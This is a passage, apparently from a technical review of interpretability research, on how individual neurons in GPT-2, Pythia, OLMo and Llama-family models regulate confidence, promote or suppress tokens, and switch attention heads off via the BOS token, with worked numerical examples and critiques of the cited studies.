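Stolfo and colleagues next asked how such large weights could have so little effect on the logits. They suspected that training had left some directions in the residual stream with almost no influence on the logits, even though W_U converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

They checked with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits W_U into three matrices:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

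The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Σ contains one singular value for each direction. If we take a step of length 1 in that direction, the singular value is the length of the resulting change in the logits. (Before the decomposition, they subtracted from each column of W_U its average over the vocabulary. This removes any shift common to all tokens, which the softmax would ignore in any case.)

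The singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero at around number 755. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space, where a neuron can add a large vector and barely change the logits. The six entropy neurons' output weights lay almost entirely in these directions. Stolfo and colleagues note that Nicola Cancedda's work had connected the same part of the residual stream with attention sinks, so entropy neurons are probably not the only components that use it. The team suspects that dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values to zero, encourages such a space to form.

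This gave them a more direct way to identify candidates. For each neuron they computed the share of its output weights that lies in the effective null space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

where V₀ contains the directions with the smallest singular values, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. If a neuron's output weights had length 5, with a component of length 4.8 inside the null space and one of 1.4 outside it, ρ would be 0.96. A random direction would have a ρ of only about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. A high value of ρ is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

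The three measures aren't enough to identify a working entropy neuron. They use only the output weights, so they don't show when the neuron fires or whether it fires strongly enough to matter. They also can't distinguish entropy neurons from anti-entropy neurons, because reversing the sign of every output weight leaves the length, the variance and ρ unchanged. Deciding how many directions count as the null space also takes judgement, although the sharp drop in GPT-2 Small makes this easier than choosing the universality threshold of 0.5.

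### Separating the two routes to the output

A neuron in the last layer can change the logits in two ways. Its output can raise some tokens' logits relative to others, which the direct logit effect measures, or it can change the normalisation scale and so rescale all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues designed an ablation that separates these effects.

Let x be the final residual-stream vector for a token, n the neuron's activation there, and n̄ its average activation. Ablating the neuron produces the vector

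x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w_out

The total effect is the average size of the resulting change in loss, ignoring its sign:

TE = average of | loss(x) − loss(x′) |

To measure the direct effect, DE, they repeated the calculation but divided x′ by the original x's normalisation scale, which blocks the second route. The quantity 1 − DE/TE then estimates how much of the neuron's effect depends on changing the scale.

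In the earlier example of halved logits, suppose that ablating a neuron removes the whole hidden part, so the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 back to 4, 2 and 0. If the top token is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 nats. If the third token is correct, the loss rises from 2.41 to 4.14. With the scale frozen, the logits stay at 2, 1 and 0 and the loss doesn't change, so the direct effect is zero and 1 − DE/TE is 1. They ignored the sign because an entropy neuron lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, and these effects would partly cancel in an ordinary average.

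Stolfo and colleagues measured both effects for their six entropy neurons and 100 randomly selected neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text from the C4 corpus. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. Roughly 80 per cent of the effect of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons depended on the normalisation scale.

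The small direct effect was almost inevitable, because the six neurons were chosen for their low logit variance, and such neurons hardly move the logits when the LayerNorm scale is fixed. But the selection did not guarantee a large total effect. A neuron with the same weights whose activation hardly varied on real text would have had a total effect near zero as well. The gap between the two effects is therefore evidence that the model uses these neurons, and that it does so through LayerNorm.

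Stolfo and colleagues then applied the test to every neuron in the last layer, so the result no longer rested on six hand-picked neurons that might be unrepresentative. The effects of the neurons with the highest ρ depended most on the scale. They used the ratio of the two effects rather than the difference because a neuron that strongly promotes one word also lengthens the stream, and so could have a large effect through the scale without being an entropy neuron. The ratio isn't a true percentage, however. If the two routes change the loss in opposite directions, blocking one of them can make the remaining effect larger than the total, and 1 − DE/TE becomes negative.

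### What the direct logit effect leaves out

Many interpretability studies hold the normalisation scale constant, as in calculating the direct logit effect, so that the contributions of different components can be added together. Ranking the final-layer neurons by the size of their direct logit effect, adjusted for their weights, would put the entropy neurons near the bottom.

The approximation can be poor for other components too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured its error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual-stream vector, then compared the exact change in the correct token's logit, where the scale adjusts, with the estimate that holds the scale fixed. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the exact change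 (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent).

This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that freezing the scale made no significant difference for random neurons. The likely reason is that a head usually contributes a much larger vector than a single neuron, so removing it changes the length of the residual stream more. The experiments also measured different things, the loss in one and a single logit in the other. The direct logit effect is therefore probably a fair summary for an ordinary neuron in the last layer, but for a component with a large output, researchers should check it against an ablation that lets the scale change.

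### From forced activations to ordinary text

Forcing L23.945 to chosen values did not show whether models use entropy neurons that way on ordinary text. Mean ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to its average, largely answers this question. It starts from the neuron's real activations, so the total effect can't come from activations that never occur. By this measure, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small do affect the model's predictions on web text. The result is also evidence against the suggestion that these neurons supply a constant bias.

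The average effect is modest, however. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together, again by setting them to their averages. Entropy fell by a little over 3 per cent, while loss rose by only 0.1 per cent, meaning the model became very slightly worse at predicting text on average. The change in entropy was about thirty times larger, as expected of neurons that adjust confidence and otherwise leave the prediction alone. The average could hide larger effects in particular situations. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron has a far greater influence when the input repeats an earlier passage.

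Mean ablation also raises a neuron's activation on tokens where it would have been near zero, because it sets the activation to its average. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a tenth of tokens and zero on the rest. Its average is 1, so the ablation lowers its activation by 9 on a tenth of tokens and raises it by 1 on all the others. If higher activation means higher entropy, entropy then falls sharply on a few tokens and rises slightly on many. The overall change of 3 per cent may therefore understate the neurons' effect on tokens where they activate strongly.

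### Removing LayerNorm altogether

If entropy neurons work by changing the normalisation scale, they should stop working in a model where the scale can't change. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the denominator in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average scale over many tokens. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed one at a time while continuing to train on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In GPT-2 Medium, they changed the final LayerNorm at step 188 of 500.

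They also trained a control model for the same number of steps without removing LayerNorm, because further training alone could alter the neurons. On held-out text from OpenWebText, GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.764, against 2.739 for the control and 2.815 for the original model, so the altered model still worked nearly as well as the control.

Baroni and colleagues ranked the final-layer neurons by the length of their output weights divided by LogitVar. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. These numbers don't correspond to L23.945, because Gurnee and colleagues used separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium. Baroni and colleagues then ablated each of the three neurons on 1,000 sequences. Every ablation increased the loss in the original model, and neuron 3144 had the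 largest effect. The effects were smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm, where ablating all three together changed neither the loss nor the entropy.

This result follows almost directly from the math. With a constant denominator, the hidden part u drops out of the formula for the logits, and a neuron in the last layer has no other way to affect the output. Further training could have given the neurons a new function, such as promoting particular tokens, but the experiment showed no sign of that. It also confirms that the small part of their output weights outside the null space has a negligible effect by itself.

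This test has a possible confound. To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues penalized differences in scale between tokens at the final LayerNorm. Entropy neurons work by creating such differences, so the penalty may have trained the altered model to use them less even before the LayerNorm was removed. The control model had no such penalty. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the scale in an unmodified model, and the results of the two tests agree.

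The entropy neurons in the altered model kept their large weights, and the unembedding matrix kept nearly the same effective null space. This is only weak evidence that the neurons still serve some purpose, because training was too short for unused weights to shrink much. With the learning rate and weight decay the researchers used for GPT-2 Medium, the decay would shrink an otherwise unused weight by at most about 0.3 per cent over the 500 steps, assuming the optimiser applied it in the usual way. A much longer run would be needed to see whether training removes entropy neurons once they no longer work.

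### Overconfidence without LayerNorm

The models without LayerNorm were also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original model. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues print the original model's error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019.

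The disabled entropy neurons don't seem to explain all of this. The entropy fell by about 12 per cent, whereas ablating the top three neurons in the original model lowered it by a little over 3 per cent. Weaker entropy neurons might account for some of the remainder. Baroni and colleagues tried a closer comparison in GPT-2 Small by ablating the top three neurons in the control model. This lowered its entropy to about 2.785, matching the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2 per cent. The team concluded that the overconfidence has more complex causes than the loss of these neurons.

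Some of the fall in entropy may have come from the extra training. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control, which had the same amount of ordinary training, and 2.381 in the model without LayerNorm. By this measure, the model without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the control, but its calibration was a little worse, with an error of 0.025 against 0.022 for the other two.

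LayerNorm also limits confidence independently of any neuron. It gives every final vector the same length, which caps how large a logit can be. Without it, the logits can grow without limit. Baroni and colleagues saw this when they ran the altered GPT-2 XL on 10,000 samples from the Pile. Three samples contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the training text, and the loss on individual tokens in them reached 5 million. Those three samples raised the average loss to 130, although the median was only 1.09. A model without this cap can therefore be extremely overconfident on unfamiliar input, even if its entropy neurons were never important.

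GPT-2 XL also differed from the smaller models in its entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 XL made it more confident "rather than" less. This is confusing because ablation had made GPT-2 Medium more confident too. If GPT-2 XL really was an exception, as they say, the ablation must have made it less confident, and the top three would include at least one strong anti-entropy neuron. Their ranking could easily produce this result, since it uses only the length of the output weights and LogitVar, which are the same for entropy and anti-entropy neurons. Researchers who apply such a ranking to a new model therefore have to ablate each candidate separately to find out whether it raises or lowers entropy.

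## Finding neurons that raise or lower particular words

The search for entropy neurons picked out neurons with an almost flat direct logit effect. Many other late-layer neurons have a large direct effect on a recognisable set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Gurnee and colleagues detected these neurons automatically from the shape of their direct logit effect across the vocabulary.

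### Three shapes

For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarity e between its output weights and each token's row of W_U. This is the direct logit effect with the lengths of the vectors divided out. Two statistics then describe its shape:

skew = average of ((e − μ)/s)³

kurtosis = average of ((e − μ)/s)⁴

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of e, and the averages run over the vocabulary. Cubing keeps the sign, so the skew is positive if the extreme values lie above the mean and negative if they lie below it. The fourth power removes the sign and magnifies outliers, so the kurtosis is high when a few tokens account for most of the spread. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

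If a neuron raises 500 of 50,000 tokens by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, its effects across the vocabulary have a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. If it lowers the same 500 tokens instead, the skew is −9.8 and the kurtosis is still 98. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, so its effect stands out only in the variance.

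| Type | Shape of the direct logit effect | Example from GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression neuron | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition neuron | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

In GPT-2's vocabulary, a leading space usually marks the start of a new word, so the partition neuron in the table presumably helps determine whether the current word has ended.

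The boundaries between the types depend on arbitrary cutoffs, and a strong prediction neuron can also have high variance. As in the search for entropy neurons, the output weights alone don't show when a neuron fires.

### Prediction first, suppression last

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in their five GPT-2 Medium models. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, but near the very end the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons. The pattern was very similar across all five seeds.

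GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce logits, so a neuron that only wrote information about an input token into the residual stream could appear to promote that token as the next word. To check whether this had affected the findings, the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which use separate matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

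A more serious problem is that the direct logit effect ignores the layers between a neuron and the output. A neuron halfway through the network might raise the score of "Paris" mainly by giving later layers information about France, and its output weights might not show this. Some of the increase in prediction neurons with depth could therefore come from the measure, which is more reliable closer to the output. The late switch to suppression is harder to explain this way, because poor reliability in earlier layers is no reason for the sign to change in the last ones.

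Mor Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward layers as building predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used the pattern to refine this claim, proposing that late layers also suppress concepts. In their account, the model first assembles candidates for the next token and then, at the very end, sharpens or calibrates the result. They did not ablate the two groups of neurons to test this sequence.

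Suppression neurons could also complicate an ablation test. If a researcher ablated a neuron that promotes years, the neurons that suppress years might fire less, and the probability of years would then fall less than expected. Gurnee and colleagues connect suppression neurons with earlier reports of this kind of compensation, called self-repair.

### Why suppression neurons fire before the words they suppress

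Gurnee and colleagues found that the suppression neurons they examined were far more active when the next token belonged to the suppressed set than when it did not. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years was more active when the next token was a year, although it might be expected to stay inactive then.

Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. After "The bakery opened in", lowering the score of "1970" can help because the text might continue with "March" or "Lyon" instead. After "The bakery sells fresh", years already have almost no probability, so suppressing them would achieve nothing.

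A suppression neuron like this can be useful even if it fires before most years, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one token in 200 is a year, the neuron fires on 2 per cent of tokens, and a year follows 20 per cent of the times it fires. The neuron then fires before 80 per cent of years and only 1.6 per cent of other tokens. If the prediction neurons had raised the probability of a year to 40 per cent in the places where it fires, the suppression neuron would improve the predictions by lowering that probability towards the actual rate of 20 per cent.

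Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. They took this as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which the model averages several noisy estimates of, say, whether a year comes next. It may do the same with near-duplicate universal neurons. If the errors were independent, averaging nine equally good estimates would cut the typical error to a third, but the team did not measure whether they are. The neurons could instead specialise in different contexts, such as years in citations and years in biographies. Ablating them singly and in groups, on different kinds of text, would help to distinguish these explanations.

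### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that shift every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They looked for these neurons because token frequencies are a sensible default prediction. A model with no information about the context would do best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text.

They began with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training corpus, the Pile, had been public. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the frequency distribution using the KL divergence:

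KL = Σ p_freq log(p_freq / p_model)

Over 10,000 tokens, the model's predictions tended to diverge less from the frequency distribution when the model was less confident. This fits the idea that the frequency distribution is a default, but some correlation of this kind is unavoidable. The frequency distribution is spread out, so a prediction that puts nearly all its probability on one token has to be far from it.

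To find individual neurons, Stolfo and colleagues defined a direction in the space of logits:

v_freq = log p_freq − average of log p_freq

This centred log-frequency vector has a positive entry for each common token and a negative entry for each rare one. They then set one neuron at a time in the last layer to its average activation, as they had for the entropy neurons. If the logits were l before the ablation and l′ after it, the corrected logits were

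l̃ = l′ + [(l·v_freq − l′·v_freq) / ‖v_freq‖²] v_freq

The correction restores the logits' original position along v_freq and keeps every other change. It therefore removes the entire effect of a neuron that moves the logits only along v_freq, and doesn't alter the effect of one that moves them only at right angles to it. As with LayerNorm, 1 − DE/TE estimates the share of the neuron's effect on the loss that comes through the blocked change, here movement along v_freq.

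In Pythia 410M, the test identified a group of neurons that depended substantially on v_freq. Ablating them changed the distance from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. The results were similar in Pythia 1B, where the frequency direction accounted for about 0.6 of the effect of the strongest examples. The share also reached about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small, but the entropy neurons there changed the distance from the frequency distribution much more than the token frequency neurons did, so token frequency neurons may matter less in that model.

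Some neurons in both models had clearly negative values of 1 − DE/TE, which suggests that their effect through v_freq partly cancels their effect on the rest of the logits.

The test requires the frequencies of tokens in the training data. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training corpus, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. Such a sample measures common tokens well, but v_freq has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and errors in the many entries for rare tokens can change the vector's direction. Researchers face the same problem with any model whose developer keeps the training data private.

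### How suppressing common words lowers confidence

When the activation of neuron 23.417, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, rises, the model's prediction moves towards the token frequency distribution and becomes less confident. This increases the loss when the model's top prediction is correct.

The output weights of such a neuron have a negative projection onto v_freq, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

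An example with a vocabulary of three tokens shows how this can work. Their overall frequencies are 60 per cent for "the", 30 for "bread" and 10 for "sourdough", which makes v_freq about (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). In some context, the model gives them probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. Subtracting v_freq from the logits changes the probabilities to about 76, 14 and 10 per cent. The KL divergence between the overall frequencies and the prediction falls from 0.31 to 0.09 nats, and the prediction's entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.71 nats. The model had given "the" a probability above its overall frequency, so lowering its score brought the prediction closer to the overall frequencies.

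The same neuron would have the opposite effect if the model were confident about a rare word. With initial probabilities of 2, 8 and 90 per cent, subtracting v_freq would raise "sourdough" to about 97 per cent. In general, adding a small multiple of v_freq to the logits changes the KL divergence at the rate

(average of v_freq under the model's prediction) − (average of v_freq under the token frequencies)

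Suppressing common tokens thus moves the model towards the default only where its prediction leans more towards common tokens than the default does.

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased on average towards common tokens. A well-calibrated model can't have this bias across all text, because its probability for each token, averaged over many contexts, should match the token's true frequency. But their plot for neuron 23.417 covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly, where the bias is plausible because common words are often the easiest to predict. They also ran the model on C4 but counted frequencies in the Pile, and the different mix of text could create some apparent bias. The neuron might be most useful if it fired mainly where the model was too confident in a common word, but we can't tell whether it does from a single average.

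### Neurons with a large effect on rare words

Liu, Wang and Li later studied which neurons matter most when the correct next token is rare. In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), they called these rare-token neurons and reported that the neurons emerge during training from an initially uniform population. They examined them in more detail in *Distributed Specialization* (2025), using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

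They set each last-layer neuron to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss on rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4. They first removed the rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and then counted those below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare. They report that other percentile cutoffs gave similar patterns.

They then ranked the neurons by effect. In the middle of the ranking, the effects roughly followed a power law:

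log |change in loss| ≈ −κ log(rank) + constant

About 1 per cent of neurons formed a plateau at the top, with consistently larger effects than those on the power law. In GPT-2 XL, whose last layer has 6,400 neurons, that would be around 64. The plateau did not appear when the researchers measured loss on common tokens. The result held for three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia.

An absolute change in loss shows that a neuron matters for rare tokens, but not whether it helps to predict them or how it works. Token frequency neurons are obvious candidates for the plateau, since neuron 23.417 promotes rare tokens in general. Liu and colleagues used the mean ablation from Stolfo and colleagues, but not the test that holds the logits fixed along v_freq. Running that test on the plateau neurons would show how far they overlap with token frequency neurons.

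Liu and colleagues also argue that rare-token neurons work together without forming separate modules. The evidence that they work together is reasonable. Relative to the number of neurons, fewer independent patterns were needed to describe 95 per cent of the variation in their activations (72 to 81 per cent) than in those of random groups (82 to 90 per cent).

The evidence against modules is weaker. The team linked neurons according to how much information their activations shared, then measured how clearly the resulting network divided into clusters. The scores were higher for rare-token neurons than for random ones in all five models tested (0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19). Only the difference in Pythia-2.8B was statistically significant, and the team took the mixed significance as a sign that the neurons are distributed. But five differences in the same direction look more like weak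 evidence for clustering than evidence against it. The paper's text and table also attribute two of the scores to different Pythia models.

A separate test fits their view better. Ablating any single attention head in the preceding layers had only a small effect on the rare-token neurons, no larger than ablating a random head. Ablating all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activations by 45 to 50 per cent. The model apparently doesn't depend on one dedicated head to activate these neurons.

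### Neurons that can push in both directions

All the models in this section so far have simple MLPs. OLMo, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use gated ones, which make the classification by skew ambiguous. A typical gated neuron has the activation

n = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Swish behaves much like GPT-2's function σ, so w_gate largely determines whether the neuron is on, but w_in·x can be positive or negative. When it is negative and the gate is open, the neuron subtracts its output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them.

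*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from "when". Negative activations therefore promote the word and positive ones suppress it, so the neuron is a prediction neuron in some contexts and a suppression neuron in others. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest activation was −6.14, but it also reached 2.67.

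To assign each neuron a single label, Gerstner and Schütze multiplied the skew by the cosine similarity between w_in and w_gate. When an input opens the gate, w_in·x, and therefore the activation, will usually be positive if these two vectors point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze caution that this guess isn't very trustworthy. In one of their case studies, the rule labels neuron 31.9634 a prediction neuron for "again", but its strongest activation suppresses that word.

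This rule identified 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. Most were in the final layers, as in GPT-2. The counts depend heavily on the cutoffs, one of which required a kurtosis more than 230 above that of a normal distribution. Because the sign is so uncertain, it is also unclear whether gated models switch from prediction to suppression at the end of the network.

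### Classifying gated neurons by what they read and write

Over 99 per cent of OLMo-7B's neurons fit none of the roles based on output weights. Gerstner and Schütze therefore developed a second scheme that covers every neuron by comparing its output weights (w_out) with both sets of input weights (w_gate and w_in). They count a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match. The sign of the match with w_gate doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

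| Class | Output weights compared with w_in | Output weights match w_gate? | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Yes | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | No | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Yes | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | No | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Yes | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | No | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron with an open gate adds more of a direction that is already present, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional classes, w_gate responds to a different direction, so the neuron might strengthen "review" only when the model predicts a noun. A proportional change neuron detects one direction with its gate and adds or subtracts that direction, depending on w_in·x.

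Gerstner and Schütze found the same broad pattern in all 12 gated models they examined, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Conditional enrichment neurons were common in the early-middle layers, and the typical neuron in the last layers had output weights somewhat opposed to w_in. They suggest that the early-middle neurons add related facts about a subject, such as Dublin for Ireland, while the late ones remove information not needed for the next prediction. They based this on the weights and a few case studies, without ablations.

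In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze took this as a sign that gated models have a quite different internal structure. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) may reconcile the results. It examines how an MLP layer cancels part of what the previous MLP layer added to the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, active neurons with opposed input and output weights produce this cancellation. In ten gated models, most or all of it comes from neurons that would strengthen the same direction if their gates were open.

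This is possible because Swish dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. If w_in·x is 4 and w_gate·x is 3, the activation is about 11.4, and an enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects. If w_gate·x falls to −1 while w_in·x stays at 4, the activation becomes about −1.1, and the neuron slightly weakens that direction. Many neurons with nearly closed gates can together have a substantial effect. Neurons in gated and non-gated models can therefore perform the same function with opposite relations between their input and output weights, so a search for matching weights would miss the shared function.

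## Finding neurons that switch attention heads off

Entropy, prediction and suppression neurons all act on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that act on attention heads in later layers. They proposed that a head is effectively off when it puts all its attention on the BOS token, and that single neurons can control how much attention the head puts there.

### How the BOS token silences a head

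For the current token d, a head's output is

o_d = Σ_s A_ds W_O v_s

where A_ds is the attention weight that d gives to token s, v_s is the value vector of s, and W_O is the matrix that converts the result back into a residual-stream vector. The weights sum to one, so more attention to BOS means less for every other token.

BOS comes first and can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every prompt. Its contribution W_O v_BOS is therefore a constant that carries no information about the text. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the norm of this contribution is also 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

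Suppose that BOS and three other tokens have equal scores before the softmax. Each receives 0.25 of the attention, so the other three hold 0.75. If the BOS score rises by 4, its exponential grows by a factor of about 54.6, and the others' share falls to 3/(3 + 54.6), or about 0.05. The three tokens keep the same weights relative to one another, so their combined contribution to the head's output is the same mixture, scaled down by a factor of about 14.

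The BOS contribution limits how small the head's output can become. Suppose the three other tokens all contribute the same vector of length 19.4, and BOS contributes a perpendicular one of length 1. The head's output then shrinks from 14.6 to 1.4, and BOS accounts for nearly half of the remaining squared length. In a head where the BOS contribution is long, attending to BOS would replace the usual output with a constant vector instead of silencing the head. The median ratio between the two lengths is 19.4, so half of the heads have a smaller ratio.

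Silencing a head is also harder in a long text. If BOS and 500 other tokens start with equal scores, raising the BOS score by 4 leaves the others with 0.90 of the attention. Reducing their share to 0.05 would require raising the BOS score by about 9.2.

### Scoring neurons against heads

To find neurons that might use this mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues computed a score for each pair of a neuron and a head:

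h = w_out · W_Qᵀ k_BOS

Here w_out is the neuron's output weight vector, rescaled to length 1. W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's query, and k_BOS is the head's key for the BOS token, which is constant for the same reason as its value. The product W_Qᵀ k_BOS is the direction in the residual stream that most increases the match between the current token's query and the BOS key. A neuron with a positive h writes along this direction, so it should increase attention to BOS when it fires, while a neuron with a negative h should reduce it. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues also scored random directions.

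The score leads to an estimate of how far an active neuron moves the BOS score:

change in BOS score = n ‖w_out‖ h / (s √d_h)

where n is the activation, ‖w_out‖ is the original length of the output weights, s is the normalisation scale before the attention layer, and d_h is the number of entries in the query (64 in GPT-2 Medium). For example, if h is 16, n‖w_out‖ is 4 and s is 2, the BOS score rises by 4, as in the calculation above.

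A high h does not establish that a neuron switches a head off, because a neuron that raised every token's score equally would leave the attention unchanged. Nor does h measure how often the neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues treated h as a heuristic and tested the best candidates by path ablation.

### Testing one path at a time

An ordinary ablation removes a neuron's output from the residual stream for every later component. If a head then behaves differently, the neuron may have affected it indirectly, through the keys and values of earlier tokens or the output of an intervening layer.

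Path ablation removes only the connection from one neuron to one attention head. The researchers first run the model normally and record how much attention the head gives to BOS and how long its output vector is. They then subtract the neuron's contribution, n times w_out, from the head's input at the current token. The earlier tokens' keys and values stay the same, and all other components receive their original inputs. The difference between the two runs is the neuron's direct effect on the head.

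Gurnee and colleagues' main example is neuron L4.3594, which has the highest score of the 4,096 neurons in layer 4 for L5.H0, the first head in the next layer. Where the neuron had a positive activation, removing it reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron's activity therefore weakens the head's output, as its score predicts.

They made these measurements on a random sample of tokens from the second half of the context, because short contexts can produce spurious effects. The first token after BOS can attend only to BOS and itself. If the two scores are equal, raising the BOS score by 4 increases BOS's share of attention from 0.50 to 0.98. With 500 other tokens at equal scores, the same change increases it from 0.002 to 0.10. Measurements from the start of a text would therefore reflect the small number of competing tokens as well as the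 strength of the neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues show five more neuron-head pairs. Neurons 411, 1625 and 2335 in layer 14 all act on L15.H8, L19.2509 acts on L20.H4, and L20.2114 acts on L22.H7. The examples include neurons with the opposite effect, which draw attention away from BOS and increase the norm of the head's output. Since three neurons act on the same head, control of a head may be shared, much as several neurons promote or suppress the same set of words.

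### Thin evidence for the neurons

These results cover six neuron-head pairs in one GPT-2 Medium model, out of about 18 million in which the neuron comes before the head. Six selected examples can't show how common the mechanism is. Path ablations of randomly chosen neurons would help show how unusual L4.3594 is.

The tests also measure only the head's output. They show that the neuron reduces this output, but not that the reduction changes the model's predictions, or that the neuron fires in contexts where the head would otherwise do harm. Deactivation neurons need a test like the one Stolfo and colleagues ran on entropy neurons, which measured the neurons' effect on the loss over ordinary text.

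A literature search found no replication in another model, though one may exist. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) lists attention-deactivation neurons among earlier explanations of attention sinks but proposes its own.

One result suggests that heads can learn to attend to BOS without neurons. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In one model, they replaced every MLP with an additional attention layer, which left no neurons in the sense used here. About 74 per cent of that model's heads formed sinks, compared with 46 per cent in the standard model. If deactivation neurons matter in ordinary models, they probably adjust a tendency that heads can also acquire without them.

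### Attention sinks in larger models

The evidence for attention sinks themselves is much broader. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 after studying models that process long texts through a sliding window. The window normally drops the earliest tokens, and they found that performance depended on keeping them.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured attention sinks in three sizes of Llama 3.1. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token (BOS) more than 0.8 of its attention on average. This applied to 46.0 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.5 per cent in the 70-billion one and 78.3 per cent in the 405-billion one. The paper also describes the last result as almost 80 per cent of the attention going to BOS, but 78.3 per cent is the share of heads, which implies only that at least about 63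 per cent of the attention goes there.

The short BOS contribution also appears in other models. Guo and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors of BOS were much shorter on average than those of other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are short as well. The first token still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. This more than makes up for the key's short length, which would lower the scores if the angle stayed the same.

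Other models also have heads that attend to BOS, and BOS contributes little in them. Only Gurnee and colleagues have tested whether individual neurons control such heads.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the signal marking BOS as a sink in LLaMA2 lies in the effective null space, the part of the residual stream where entropy neurons also write. He defined this space as the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values, which gives 256 of the 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. In that model, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very large vector to the BOS token's stream, almost entirely within these directions. The vector persists until the last few layers erase it, so heads can use it to recognise BOS throughout most of the network. It has little direct effect on the logits.

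Removing these directions from the stream after the early layers greatly increased the loss. Cancedda had removed them from every token, so this didn't show that the important signal was at BOS. To test that, he exchanged the filtered parts of the vectors between tokens at the same position in different texts. This left BOS intact, because it has the same vector in every text, but disrupted the other tokens. The last 5 per cent of directions no longer had a special effect on the loss. The effect returned when he filtered BOS alone. This is good evidence that the model depends on the null-space signal mainly at BOS.

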